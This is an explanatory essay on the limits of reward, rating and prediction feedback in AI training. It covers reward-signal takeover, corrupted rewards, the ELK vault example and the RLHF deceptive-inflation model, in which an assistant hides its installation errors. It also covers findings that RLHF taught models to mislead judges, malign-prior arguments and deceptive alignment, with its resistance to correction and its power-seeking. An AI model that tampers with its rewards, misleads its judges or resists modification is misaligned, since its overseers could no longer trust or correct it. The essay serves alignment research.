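The agent must therefore give up little to run the test, compared with what it could gain. Cohen thinks this will usually be true, since a brilliant agent can usually think of an experiment that requires little sacrifice. But he also says he has designed an agent for which the assumption of rational planning fails, so he doesn't think the argument applies to every possible design.

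The agent must also not begin with a strong bias toward the distal model. Whether it does depends heavily on the setting, as Cohen illustrates with chess. A program whose only actions are chess moves can explain its rewards with "I get a reward when I win". The proximal model would have to describe a planet, a computer on it and the software that checks who won. That model is so much more complicated that a rational program would never use a move to test it. But an agent that works with computers and cameras has to model them anyway, so "my reward is what this camera sees" adds few bits.

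The conclusion that an agent that prefers the proximal model would cause a catastrophe requires two further assumptions. One is that an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably gain lasting control of its reward, unless some theoretical argument shows that it can't. The other is that a sufficiently advanced agent will beat humans in any contest it is able to win. Such an agent could always use more energy to reduce the chance that an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a human damages its camera, and Cohen and Hutter conclude that it would leave no energy for people to survive on. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (2024) restates this conclusion, also on the condition that the agent's action space makes such an outcome possible. Anyone who doubts these two assumptions can still accept that rewards fail to rule out the proximal model.

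### When any reward might be corrupt

Taking over the signal is only one way for a reward to go wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) covers hijacked signals, faulty sensors and badly designed scoring programs in a single mathematical model. One of its examples is a program that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained on a boat-racing game in 2016. The program learned to circle a small lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which earned a high score but lost every race. Because circling earned a high score every time, averaging the scores would not remove the error.

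In the model, every state of the world has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function converts it into the reward that the learner observes. The learner's regret is the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the world from the start. Everitt and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem: if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, then any learner's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible learner.

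The proof pairs each world with a mirror image, in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. For example, a house robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower, where water may have short-circuited its sensor, and 0 in the kitchen. These rewards are correct in one world, but in its mirror image the shower is really worth 0 and the kitchen 1. Like the spam filter that always observed the same symbol, the robot cannot tell which world it is in. Over 100 rounds, its expected regret is at least 50 in one of the two worlds, out of a possible 100.

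Everitt and colleagues say the theorem isn't surprising, since allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between observed and true reward. They therefore make the task easier by limiting the number of corrupt states, letting the learner reach any state and stay there, and requiring high true rewards to be common. Even then, they construct a set of possible worlds in which two sensible agents do almost as badly as possible. One agent maximizes observed reward, while the other tries to maximize true reward and treats observed reward only as evidence about it.

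Suppose there are ten states, with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. After visiting them all, the agent that cares about true reward settles in the state with an observed reward of 1. But a second world could have the same observed rewards and only two corrupt states, with that state's true reward being 0.1 and the true reward of the state observed as 0.1 being 1. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so in the second it stays in the wrong state and loses 0.9 per round forever. With n such states, the loss per round can be 1 − 1/n.

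So an agent that doesn't value the signal for its own sake can still do as badly as one that pursues it. This is a worst-case result, and an agent whose prior happened to match the actual pattern of corruption could do much better. But that success would come from the prior, because the observed rewards are the same in both worlds.

### How feedback from elsewhere can help

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it. If the reward it observes there is too high, it gets no evidence from other states to contradict it. Everitt and colleagues call feedback decoupled if an agent in one state can receive information about the reward of another. Stories are one example, since an agent can hear a story about a situation far from where it is. Stories could become corrupt too, and Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent finding a place where it hears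 only stories about its own greatness. But the agent could compare those stories with what it hears elsewhere.

For this to work, corruption must depend on where the agent is when it receives the information, not on which state the information is about. The designers must also know an upper limit, q, on how many places are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent that can reach every place can learn the true reward of every state in a finite expected time, if it can observe each state's reward from either

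- at least one place that is known to be safe, or
- more than 2q places.

With more than 2q places, a majority vote gives the right answer, because at most q reports are wrong and all the correct ones agree. For example, five places are enough if up to two may be corrupt. Once the agent knows the true rewards, it can plan for them, and its average regret per round falls toward zero.

In a small case, the agent can identify the true rewards from even fewer reports. Suppose there are two rooms, at most one of them corrupt, and each room gives the agent a report on both. Both rooms report a reward of 0 for the first room and 1 for the second. These rewards must be right, because both rooms would have to be corrupt for them to be wrong. If each room instead reports only its own reward, the same numbers leave three of the four reward functions possible, because the agent can rule out only the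 case in which both reports are wrong.

This solution fails if all the sources share an error. If dirt is hidden under a rug, five cameras that can't see under rugs will all show a clean floor. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that, without limits on corruption, an agent can't distinguish a world with no corrupt states from one where every state is corrupt in a consistent way. They also think that irrational human behavior and mistaken evaluations probably need different assumptions. Decoupled approval, a training method in which the learner takes one action and receives a rating for another, uses a related idea.

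### Does the reward become the goal?

By definition, Cohen's agent chooses whatever actions its model predicts will earn the most reward. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, objects that training with rewards doesn't generally produce such an agent. In many common methods, a neural network chooses an action, and a separate training algorithm then adjusts the network to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The network may never receive the reward as an input, and the procedure doesn't require it to represent reward. On Turner's account, the reward can shape the network's behavior without becoming its goal.

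For example, the office robot received a 1 for scrubbing dried mud, so the training algorithm made it more likely to scrub when there was mud. The robot never sent a constant 1 through the score cable, so no reward made it more likely to do that. Even if the robot later understood what the cable does, it might have no reason to use the cable. A commenter who defended this view against Cohen compared such a system to a monk who knows that narcotics would feel more rewarding than meditation, but declines them because he knows they would change what he cares about.

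Cohen argues that some tasks can't be done well without working out what earns reward. On Hear This Idea, he describes an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use its first few attempts at each game to form and test guesses about what produces reward, then use the remaining attempts to exploit what it found. A network that succeeds across many such games must therefore pursue reward deliberately. Cohen argues that it makes no difference whether the network pursues reward for its own sake or for some further purpose, because the behavior is the same.

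This is a good reason to expect some trained networks to form beliefs about what earns points, but a weaker reason to expect them to take control of the reward signal. In all of those games, the points on the screen match the reward recorded in the training computer's memory. A network that pursues the points would do exactly as well as one that pursues the record, so we can't tell from its success which it has learned to pursue. Cohen found the same ambiguity between the box and the camera. His idealized agent runs a test to find out which one determines its reward, then pursues that one. A network that pursues points on the screen might never run the test, or might learn the result and go on pursuing points.

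Turner's objection is therefore strong against the prediction that reward-trained systems will seek reward, but it doesn't affect Demski's claim about what feedback can rule out. If the robot happens to send a constant 1 through the cable during training, the algorithm will reinforce whatever led to that action. Every score after that will be 1, so none can discourage the action. Never trying the cable, or having come to care about floors, may well keep a robot safe, but that protection comes from its history and inductive bias.

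A system can also cause harm without treating reward as its goal. The boat-racing program needed no concept of reward to keep circling the lagoon. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that an agent learns one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. They argue that, under some further simplifying assumptions, such an agent is still likely to have an incentive to seek power, for example by avoiding shutdown. Whether a network learns a goal at all is open to dispute. Almost any behavior maximizes some reward function if we choose the function afterward, so attributing a goal to a network is informative only if it helps predict what the network will do next.

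### Agents that judge by a utility function they already have

In the comments below "Complete Feedback", the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes asked Demski whether observation-utility agents could solve wireheading and human manipulation, at least in principle. Daniel Dewey proposed these agents in 2011 as an alternative to reward maximizers. An observation-utility agent has a utility function, which assigns a value to each possible course of events. It predicts what would follow from each plan and evaluates the predictions with its current utility function, rather than by how much reward it would receive later.

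Suppose the office robot is choosing between three plans for the next ten rounds, and honest cleaning works nine times out of ten:

| Plan | Total score received | Rounds with a clean floor | Camera pictures of a clean floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the floor | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Send a constant 1 through the cable | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Tape a photo of a clean floor over the lens | 10 | 0 | 10 |

A robot that maximizes its score will choose the cable or the photo, but a robot whose utility function counts clean floors will clean, because it predicts that the other plans would leave the floor dirty. It also has no reason to rewrite its utility function to count dirty floors as clean, because it would evaluate the rewrite with its present function, which gives dirty floors no value. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter apply a similar principle to reinforcement learning in *Designing agent incentives to avoid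 reward tampering*. Their agent evaluates future outcomes with its current reward function, which removes the incentive to tamper with that function.

This addresses one form of wireheading, but only if the utility function measures the right thing. A robot whose function counts pictures of clean floors will leave the cable alone but tape the photo over the lens. Dewey's utility functions apply to the agent's whole history of actions and observations, so a designer could write one that gives a low value to any history in which the robot covers the lens. She would then need to do the same for every other way of making a dirty floor look clean, such as using rugs or mirrors.

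For more complicated goals, designers probably can't write the utility function by hand. *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) argues that an agent with almost any goal people would want to give it will need a learned utility function, typically one trained on examples of states labeled with their utilities. Those labels are also feedback that comes through a channel. If the robot learned what "clean" means from the 1,000 camera scores above, the ten mistakes would favor "no dirt where the camera can see it" over "no dirt on the floor" by the same 81 bits. The robot wouldn't want to seize the score cable, but it might sweep crumbs under the desk.

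Byrnes himself is doubtful about most existing reward functions. In a later post, *Reward Function Design*, he distinguishes "behaviorist" reward functions from ones that use interpretability, which draw on what is happening inside the system. He argues that behaviorist ones lead to scheming, in which a system works against its trainers while appearing to cooperate.

A learned utility function also raises the question of when learning should stop. If the designers freeze the function, any mistakes become permanent, and the agent has a reason to resist correction, because a corrected agent would bring about outcomes that its present function values less. If the function keeps changing and the agent plans for the one it expects to have later, it can gain by influencing what it learns. Suppose the caretaker will decide tomorrow whether the robot should care about floors or wastebaskets. Since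 wastebaskets are easier, the robot would benefit from talking him into choosing them. It would have no such incentive if it treated his answer purely as evidence about a fact it can't change, such as what he wanted before the conversation. But then the designers would have to specify how his answers relate to that fact, including how to recognize an answer he gave only because the robot persuaded him.

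## Why can human judgement not rule out answers that only look right?

A person who rates an AI system can respond only to what she believes it did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 case in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the viewers believed it was holding the ball and gave it good feedback.

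The human-manipulation hypothesis, under which anything that wins approval is good, predicts all of this feedback, including the mistakes. As with wireheading and the office camera, the "grasp the ball" hypothesis can at best predict the feedback equally well, and only if it accounts for what the viewers could see. Unlike a camera's output, a human judge's feedback depends on her beliefs, which a system can influence by what it shows and tells her.

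### The diamond and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its main part, a predictor, takes recent camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the forecast footage looks good, and the system searches for actions whose forecasts they would like. Many action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the forecast footage.

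Some of these sequences would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still show a diamond on its pedestal. To forecast that footage correctly, the predictor has to predict the tampering too. Information about the tampering is therefore somewhere in the predictor's latents, but nobody could get it from the footage.

An obvious fix is to add a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The trainers can supply reliable answers only for situations they understand, so they train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope it will then answer hard questions honestly.

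Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. Suppose the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, while people think in terms of places such as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The direct translator finds the diamond's coordinates, checks which place contains them, and answers accordingly. The human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions, without looking up the coordinates.

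The human simulator and the direct translator agree on every easy case. If a robber walks out with the diamond in plain view, both answer no, and if the diamond stays where it is, both answer yes. They disagree only when a person would be wrong, and the trainers left those cases out because they had no way to label them correctly. If one is included by accident, its label will be the person's mistaken belief, so the human simulator will match it and the direct translator won't. Systematic mistakes like these favor the wrong hypothesis, as the office robot's ten wrong scores did.

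The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares a world where the diamond is safe with one where a thief has stolen it and hacked the camera to hide the theft. The footage is the same in both, so the human simulator must give the same answers in both. A direct translator would say that the diamond is safe in the first world and not in the second. But a judge who has only the footage can't reward the direct translator for answering differently, because she doesn't know which world she is looking at.

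Christiano and colleagues claim that the two reporters make identical errors on the training data, so something other than the data must decide between them. They don't claim that training would produce the human simulator. They count an answer as a failure only if the system understands the question, has the information to answer it correctly, and still gives an answer that is plainly wrong. A reporter that says the diamond is in the vault, while the predictor forecasts footage of a fake, meets all three conditions.

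### What a judge with a partial view rewards

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this worry mathematically for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for training chatbots. In RLHF, people compare pairs of behaviors and pick the one they think is better. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training makes behavior with a high predicted reward more likely.

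In their model, the AI's behavior produces a sequence of states, s, which has a true value G(s). The judge doesn't see s. She sees observations, o, and gives each sequence s′ that might have occurred a probability B(s′ | o). Her choices then depend on an average over what she thinks may have happened:

apparent value of s = sum over all s′ of B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

The greater the difference in apparent value between two behaviors, the more likely the judge is to pick the one that appears more valuable. She is honest and has exactly the right values, and she is limited only by what she can see.

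Lang and colleagues assume for this part of the analysis that a given state always produces the same observation. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF then learns the apparent value of each sequence, up to a constant, and trains the AI to maximize the average apparent value. The same holds for direct preference optimization, which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

A sequence has an overestimation error if its apparent value is higher than its true value, and an underestimation error if it is lower. In both cases, the size of the error is the difference. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two ways in which one policy, or rule for choosing actions, can be worse than another:

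- A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its average apparent value are both higher than the other policy's.
- A policy shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its average true value are both lower than the other policy's.

Deceptive inflation means making things look better than they are, while overjustification means wasting effort on proving how good they are. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who has one hour a week with an advisor. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes but spends the whole hour on it, leaving no time to plan what comes next.

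They prove that at least one of these problems must occur whenever the policy that looks best differs from the one that is truly best. The policy that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best policy, so its apparent value minus its true value is larger. For any policy, this difference equals its average overestimation error minus its average underestimation error. The policy that looks best must therefore have a higher overestimation error, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower underestimation error, which is overjustification.

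Neither definition requires intention. A policy can show deceptive inflation without internally representing the judge, as long as training favored the policy because of the judge's false beliefs.

### A hidden error message

In one of the paper's examples, an AI assistant installs software on a user's computer, and the judge sees only a log. The assistant first installs the drivers for a graphics card, and can then try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs run on the card.

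Installing the drivers is worth 1. A successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The assistant can also add a command that suppresses error messages. If the installation then fails, the log contains nothing about CUDA, and the failure subtracts 6 instead of 5 because the user dislikes hidden failures. If the log shows only the drivers, the assistant may have stopped there, for a total of 1, or hidden a failure, for a total of −5.

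Suppose that CUDA installs successfully half the time and the judge considers the two explanations of a silent log equally likely. A silent log then has an apparent value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, whereas a failure she can see is worth 1 − 5 = −4. Suppressing the message makes a failure look better to her by 2, although it actually makes the outcome worse by 1.

If the assistant logs its errors, its average value is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5, and the judge estimates it correctly. If it suppresses them, its average value is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3, but it appears to the judge to be 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5. Because 4.5 is higher than 3.5, RLHF will teach the assistant to suppress its errors. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation error of 1.5.

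This judge already thinks that half of all silent logs hide a failure. Suppression would stop helping the assistant only if she put that probability above 5/6, or about 83%. But more suspicion causes a different problem if the installation is unlikely to work. Suppose it succeeds only 10% of the time, so the assistant should stop after the drivers, and the judge is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure.

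| What the assistant does | True value, 50% success | Apparent value, 50% suspicion | True value, 10% success | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and suppresses errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| Stops after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |

In the 10% case, stopping is the best policy but looks the worst to the judge. Training would teach the assistant to attempt an installation that will probably fail and to log the failure, because the logged failure proves that it isn't hiding anything. This is overjustification, and it loses 3.5 compared with stopping. Making the judge more or less suspicious of silent logs would not help. Stopping always leaves a silent log, while a suppressed attempt leaves either the same silent log or a visible success, so the attempt looks better at any level of suspicion.

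Lang and colleagues trained a small learner on the choices of a simulated judge, and it adopted the policies predicted in the table. They also point out that a judge who knew the assistant's policy and reasoned perfectly about its effects could give correct feedback without seeing any logs. But the policy keeps changing during training. The judge's 50% suspicion that a silent log hides a failure is reasonable at the start but badly wrong by the end, when every silent log hides one.

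### Correcting for what the judge believes

A learner that knew what the judge could see might avoid taking her choices at face value. To find out how much this would help, Lang and colleagues suppose that the learner knows exactly what she believes after every observation. They prove that a value function fits all her choices if and only if it has the form

G + G′ + c

where G is the true value function and c is a constant. G′ can be any function that satisfies two conditions. It must be a total of rewards for individual states, and its average under the judge's beliefs must be zero for every observation. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such G′ the ambiguity. If zero is the only member, her choices identify the true values up to a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

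In the CUDA example, other reward functions fit the judge's choices. A successful installation produces the same log and has a reward of 10 whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If the judge thinks the two cases are equally likely, her choices also fit a reward of −90 for success with normal logging and 110 for success with suppressed errors, because these average to 10. An assistant trained on those rewards would suppress errors every time, even though its model of the judge is perfect.

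Another of the paper's examples has no such ambiguity. The assistant installs Python and then NumPy, a Python package. By default, the log mentions NumPy only if its installation fails, so a log that mentions only Python could mean that NumPy is installed or that the assistant never tried. Suppose an empty log is worth 0 and a visible NumPy failure without Python is worth −1, so a failure lowers the value by 1. If a visible failure after installing Python is worth 0, then installing Python and stopping must be worth 1. Now suppose the log that mentions only Python has an apparent value of 3.5, and the learner knows the judge thinks both explanations equally likely. Installing both successfully must then be worth 6, because 1 and 6 average to 3.5.

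When Lang and colleagues gave their simulated learner the correct model of the judge, it found the best policy in three of four test cases, all of which ordinary RLHF had got wrong. It failed in the CUDA case with 50% success. They attribute one of the three successes to luck because, under their theory, harmful alternatives still fit the feedback in that case too. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the learner's model of the judge cause only small errors in the values it infers.

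People don't really assign probabilities to every possible history of a computer, so Lang and Forré propose a model that is closer to how a judge might think. Their human belief model consists of

- a list of features that the judge cares about,
- the true strength of each feature in every possible behavior,
- the strength that she believes each feature has when she sees a given observation, and
- the range of weights that she might put on the features.

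A behavior's true value is the weighted sum of its true feature strengths. A human evaluator's rating uses the same weights but applies them to the feature strengths she believes the behavior has. The belief model is complete if any change to the weights that leaves all her ratings the same also leaves all the true values the same, in which case her ratings leave no ambiguity about the true values. The model is guaranteed to be complete if every behavior's true list of feature strengths is a weighted sum of the lists she believes. In partial monitoring, the same kind of test determines whether a game is globally observable.

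Lang and Forré illustrate the condition with a person who reviews computer code and cares about security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. She rates four pieces of code and sees no vulnerabilities, but misses one that is there. Her ratings are therefore consistent with any weight on vulnerabilities, including a large positive one. A system that learned from these ratings could end up seeking vulnerabilities.

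Now she rates a fifth piece of code and notices that it has a vulnerability. To her, this is the only difference between it and the piece whose vulnerability she missed. If she gives the fifth piece −5 and the other one 3, the weight on vulnerabilities must be −8, and the learner can conclude that the code she rated 3 is really worth −5. But it can do so only if it knows that the code contained a vulnerability and that she hadn't noticed it.

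It isn't clear how a learner would know this. Lang and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Sören Mindermann and Stuart Armstrong showing that a learner can't infer both a person's values and her way of choosing from her choices without further assumptions. Experiments with human raters suggest that beliefs are also hard to determine. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) found that people's preferences between behaviors depend on what they believe the agent is capable of, and that simple interventions can change those beliefs. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) analyzes the PRISM dataset, where ratings of identical content ranged from one end of the scale to the other. This variation needn't involve any persuasion, but it makes it hard to tell what a particular judge believed when she gave a rating.

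Lang and Forré therefore relax the requirement. A learner can replace the true belief model with another that covers it, meaning that the substitute can represent every combination of true values and ratings that the true model can. If the substitute is also complete, it leads to the correct values. They suggest building one from the internal features of a large AI model, and leave the experiments to future work. The substitute would need features for what the code does as well as for what the reviewer thinks it does. Finding the features for what the code does is close to the direct translator's task in the vault.

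### When ratings rewarded persuasion

The theory does not settle whether ordinary training produces answers that only look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two language models of about 7 billion parameters each, small by current standards. They compared each model before and after RLHF to see whether its answers had become more correct or only more convincing.

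Wen and colleagues recruited people to judge a language model's answers on two tasks. In the first, the model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five people judged these answers, with the passage in front of them and three minutes for each. In the second task, the model wrote programs. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on tests of their own. For each task, the judges evaluated answers to 250 questions without knowing whether an answer came from before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct judgements.

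For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one version of the model with a reward model that imitated people's evaluations of such arguments, and another with a reward model built from general chatbot preferences. For programming, they had too few human evaluations to train a reward model. Because the students usually relied on a couple of simple tests, they instead rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with a student's verdict, close to the 0.63 between two students' verdicts.

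| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, evaluations of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Rose by 18.3 points |

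Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the judges weren't facing harder questions after RLHF. In the first row, the judges were wrong 58.5% of the time after RLHF when choosing between two options, which is worse than chance.

The judges' comments help explain why wrong answers can look right. After RLHF, the reading model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with consistent but false arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and had fewer of the errors people usually look for, but still failed the more demanding tests.

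Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading answers with a probe, a simple classifier applied to a network's internal activity. The same method had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them in response to a trigger. It did no better than chance on the models that had become misleading through ordinary RLHF.

These results show that a standard training method could raise approval with almost no gain in correctness, even though nobody had set out to make the models misleading. They don't show that either model had learned the human-manipulation hypothesis. Training might have made the reading model argue more persuasively for whatever answer it chose, without any internal estimate of what the judges would believe.

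### Would a better-informed judge close the gap?

In many cases, judges accept wrong answers because they know too little, and more time, better tools and a fuller view would help them accept fewer. The assistant couldn't have hidden its failed installation from a judge with a complete record of its commands. Wen and colleagues knew which reading answers were correct because three to five people had answered each question without a time limit, and they checked each program with 34 tests on average instead of two. Better judges existed for those tasks and were only more expensive. As a compromise, Lang and colleagues mention combining a few costly evaluations based on a full view with many cheap ones based on a partial view.

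But more time isn't always enough. The evaluations behind the first row of the table came from people with no time limit, and the model trained to satisfy an imitation of their judgement still misled the judges who had three minutes.

The vault is harder, because the predictor may have information that no person has. Christiano and colleagues agree that installing many independent sensors would be sensible, but they don't want to depend on this, since it works only until the system finds a plan that fools all of them. Instead, they consider several ways to improve the judge, and for each one they look for a reporter that would pass the training and still give false answers.

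Suppose a person operates the vault herself, tries to fool other people, and then labels the footage. If she exploits one of a hundred software flaws that people could think of, an observer may not think to check that one. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer will then give the wrong answer and be penalized in training. A reporter that simulates an observer who checks all hundred flaws will answer correctly, but it will still wrongly say that the diamond is safe if the vault's AI fools that observer using a fact about transistors that no human knows.

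The trainers could use AI assistants to teach people about transistors, perhaps through debate or similar methods. This would rule out reporters that simulate people with today's knowledge, but not one that simulates the best-informed person the assistants could produce. Christiano and colleagues worry that acquiring knowledge by training a network to make predictions may take much less computing power than explaining the same things to people. For instance, a network might predict how a protein folds using a fraction of the computing power needed by one that could also explain why. Human understanding would then lag behind the predictor's unless developers were willing to use far more computing power.

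The most speculative proposal is for people to adopt whatever model of the world makes the best predictions, even if they could never have discovered it themselves. But that model might have no concept that corresponds to a diamond. People could use it to forecast the footage and still not know how to answer the question.

Each improvement eliminates some human simulators and leaves one that simulates the improved judge. To eliminate them all, the judge would have to understand everything the predictor has learned that bears on the question. The requirement is this strict because Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy if they can describe any plausible case in which it fails, however unlikely. Their examples therefore don't show that better judges would fail in practice. Simulating a team of experts with AI assistants might be much harder for a network to learn than reading off where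 the diamond is. Improving the judge could then help, even though both reporters still fit the data.

A better-informed judge also needs information that the system under evaluation can't distort. Lang and colleagues leave this problem out of their mathematics by assuming that what the judge sees depends only on the state of the world, not directly on the AI's actions. They illustrate the problem with an AI system that manages someone's assets and also tells her how they are doing. It could tell her that they are growing when they aren't, and more frequent reports from the same system wouldn't help her find out. Christiano and colleagues similarly assume that the AI assistants that would help people understand the vault already report their findings honestly.

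## Why can true-or-false feedback not rule out a predictor with goals?

A trainer could try to avoid the problems of rewards and ratings by scoring a system only on whether its predictions come true. If a weather program gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, the trainer scores that forecast against whether it rains. The trainer doesn't label either outcome as good, and flattering the trainer wouldn't improve the program's score.

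Steven Byrnes suggested calling a system trained on true-or-false feedback "purely epistemic", but Demski objected that the training can't rule out agentic hypotheses. It selects hypotheses that predict well, regardless of how they do it. An honest hypothesis models the world and reports the result. An agentic one might have an aim, work out that people will keep listening if its predictions are accurate, and predict accurately until a false prediction would serve that aim.

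Suppose an honest forecaster and an agentic one have made the same forecasts about an office building for ten years, so the feedback has left the odds between them unchanged. One night the honest forecaster would give a 90% chance of a flood in the server room, but the agentic one gives 0.1%, so nobody checks. If the flood happens, the odds shift toward the honest forecaster by a factor of 900, or about 10 bits. A learner that began with even odds would then reject the agentic forecaster, but only after the servers had flooded.

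### A civilization inside a short program

An agentic forecaster could survive several such lies if it started with much better odds than the honest one. In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that this could happen under the universal prior, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff devised. The universal prior gives weight to every computer program that prints a sequence of symbols, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. To predict the next symbol, the learner adds up the weights of the programs that have printed everything seen so far. No real computer can do this exactly, but theorists use it as a standard for ideal prediction.

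Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out Christiano's argument in more detail. The prior penalizes long programs but not slow ones, so a short program can have a high weight even if it simulates the whole history of a universe. For example, a few bytes can specify the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off. Xu guesses that about 16 bytes could specify those rules, a starting pattern from which intelligent life would evolve, and a way to read output from one cell. For such universes in general, he gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. He estimates that anyone using the prior for an important decision would have supplied at least a million bytes of observations, so even 1,000 bytes would be a small part of any program that fits them.

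Suppose the inhabitants of such a universe discover that their physics is very simple. They might conclude that another civilization could be running short programs, including theirs, to make predictions. If they wanted to influence that civilization, they could simulate it, work out what its sensors record, and write the same sequence in places that a simple program would be likely to read as output. Their program would then fit the data as well as one that nobody was manipulating. They could write a different sequence when the other civilization faced an important decision.

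One objection is that a program that predicts accurately and then deceives must be longer than one that only predicts accurately, because it has to include the switch. Xu replies that the program contains only physics and a starting pattern. The inhabitants think of the deception themselves, so it adds nothing to the length.

The argument still requires a lot of the simulated universe and its inhabitants. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, no longer thinks it is obviously flawed, but lists several conditions it depends on:

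- The universe must have a short description.
- Intelligent life must evolve there without being written into the program, and probably fairly early, because it can take many bits to specify a very late moment.
- The inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other universes.
- They must have enough computing power to run the simulations.
- They may have to coordinate with other civilizations that are trying to do the same.

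The civilization making the predictions must also live in a universe that a computer could simulate. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

Michael Cohen doubts that the inhabitants could know where to write. In *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, he considers a program with 80 instructions, each of which might output a 0, a 1 or nothing. There are 3^80 (about 10^38) possible arrangements, and nothing inside the simulated universe indicates which is the real one. Christiano answers that the inhabitants could write to many possible outputs at once. They also only have to do better than a program that predicts a camera on Earth by simulating our universe. That program has to specify which camera to read, and Christiano thinks this would take more bits than specifying something a whole civilization had made easy to find.

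*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* also objects that no civilization in a computable universe could use the universal prior itself, and that any practical substitute would probably favor fast programs over programs that simulate galaxies. A commenter replied that an agentic hypothesis only has to predict more efficiently than the learner that contains it. An expert on a government panel, for instance, can guess what will make officials trust him without simulating the government. But the commenter agreed that a learner that already made the best possible use of its computing power would not have this problem.

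Limiting the programs' length and running time makes the method computable and keeps a useful guarantee. As a commenter on Wyeth's post explained, the learner's total error will exceed that of any program in the class by at most that program's length in bits. If the honest program is 1,000 bits long, the learner can lose up to 1,000 bits in total, however long it runs. That allows 100 false predictions that each lose as much as the one about the flood. Another commenter said more generally that a predictor with goals could have a very good average score and still choose when to be wrong.

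### Optimizers that training produces

Evan Hubinger and co-authors described a similar problem for neural networks, without simulated universes, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training is an optimizer because it searches for network settings that give a low error. The network it finds may also be an optimizer, which they call a mesa-optimizer, that searches among possible outputs or plans for those that best meet some objective. That objective can differ from the training objective as long as pursuing it gives good results in training.

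Searching for something doesn't by itself make a predictor dangerous. A network that predicts a chess champion's moves might do it by searching for strong moves, without any aim beyond the board. The more worrying case is what Hubinger and co-authors call deceptive alignment, in which a network performs well during training to prevent the trainer from changing its objective. They give three conditions for this:

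- The network's objective must extend beyond the current example, to what happens after later updates.
- The network must model the fact that training is selecting it, and for what.
- It must expect the threat of modification to end eventually.

A predictor trained on one forecast at a time has no obvious reason to develop an objective that extends beyond that forecast, but feedback on whether each forecast was true wouldn't rule out such an objective. For a predictor with this kind of objective to emerge, the network must be large enough to represent a planner, and training must find one, which depends on its inductive bias.

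These assumptions differ from Christiano's. In his argument, the agentic program needs a short description, but nobody has to find it, because the universal prior includes every program. The neural network case doesn't require a civilization to evolve, but it does require a particular training procedure to produce a network with a lasting aim.

### Two forecasts that both come true

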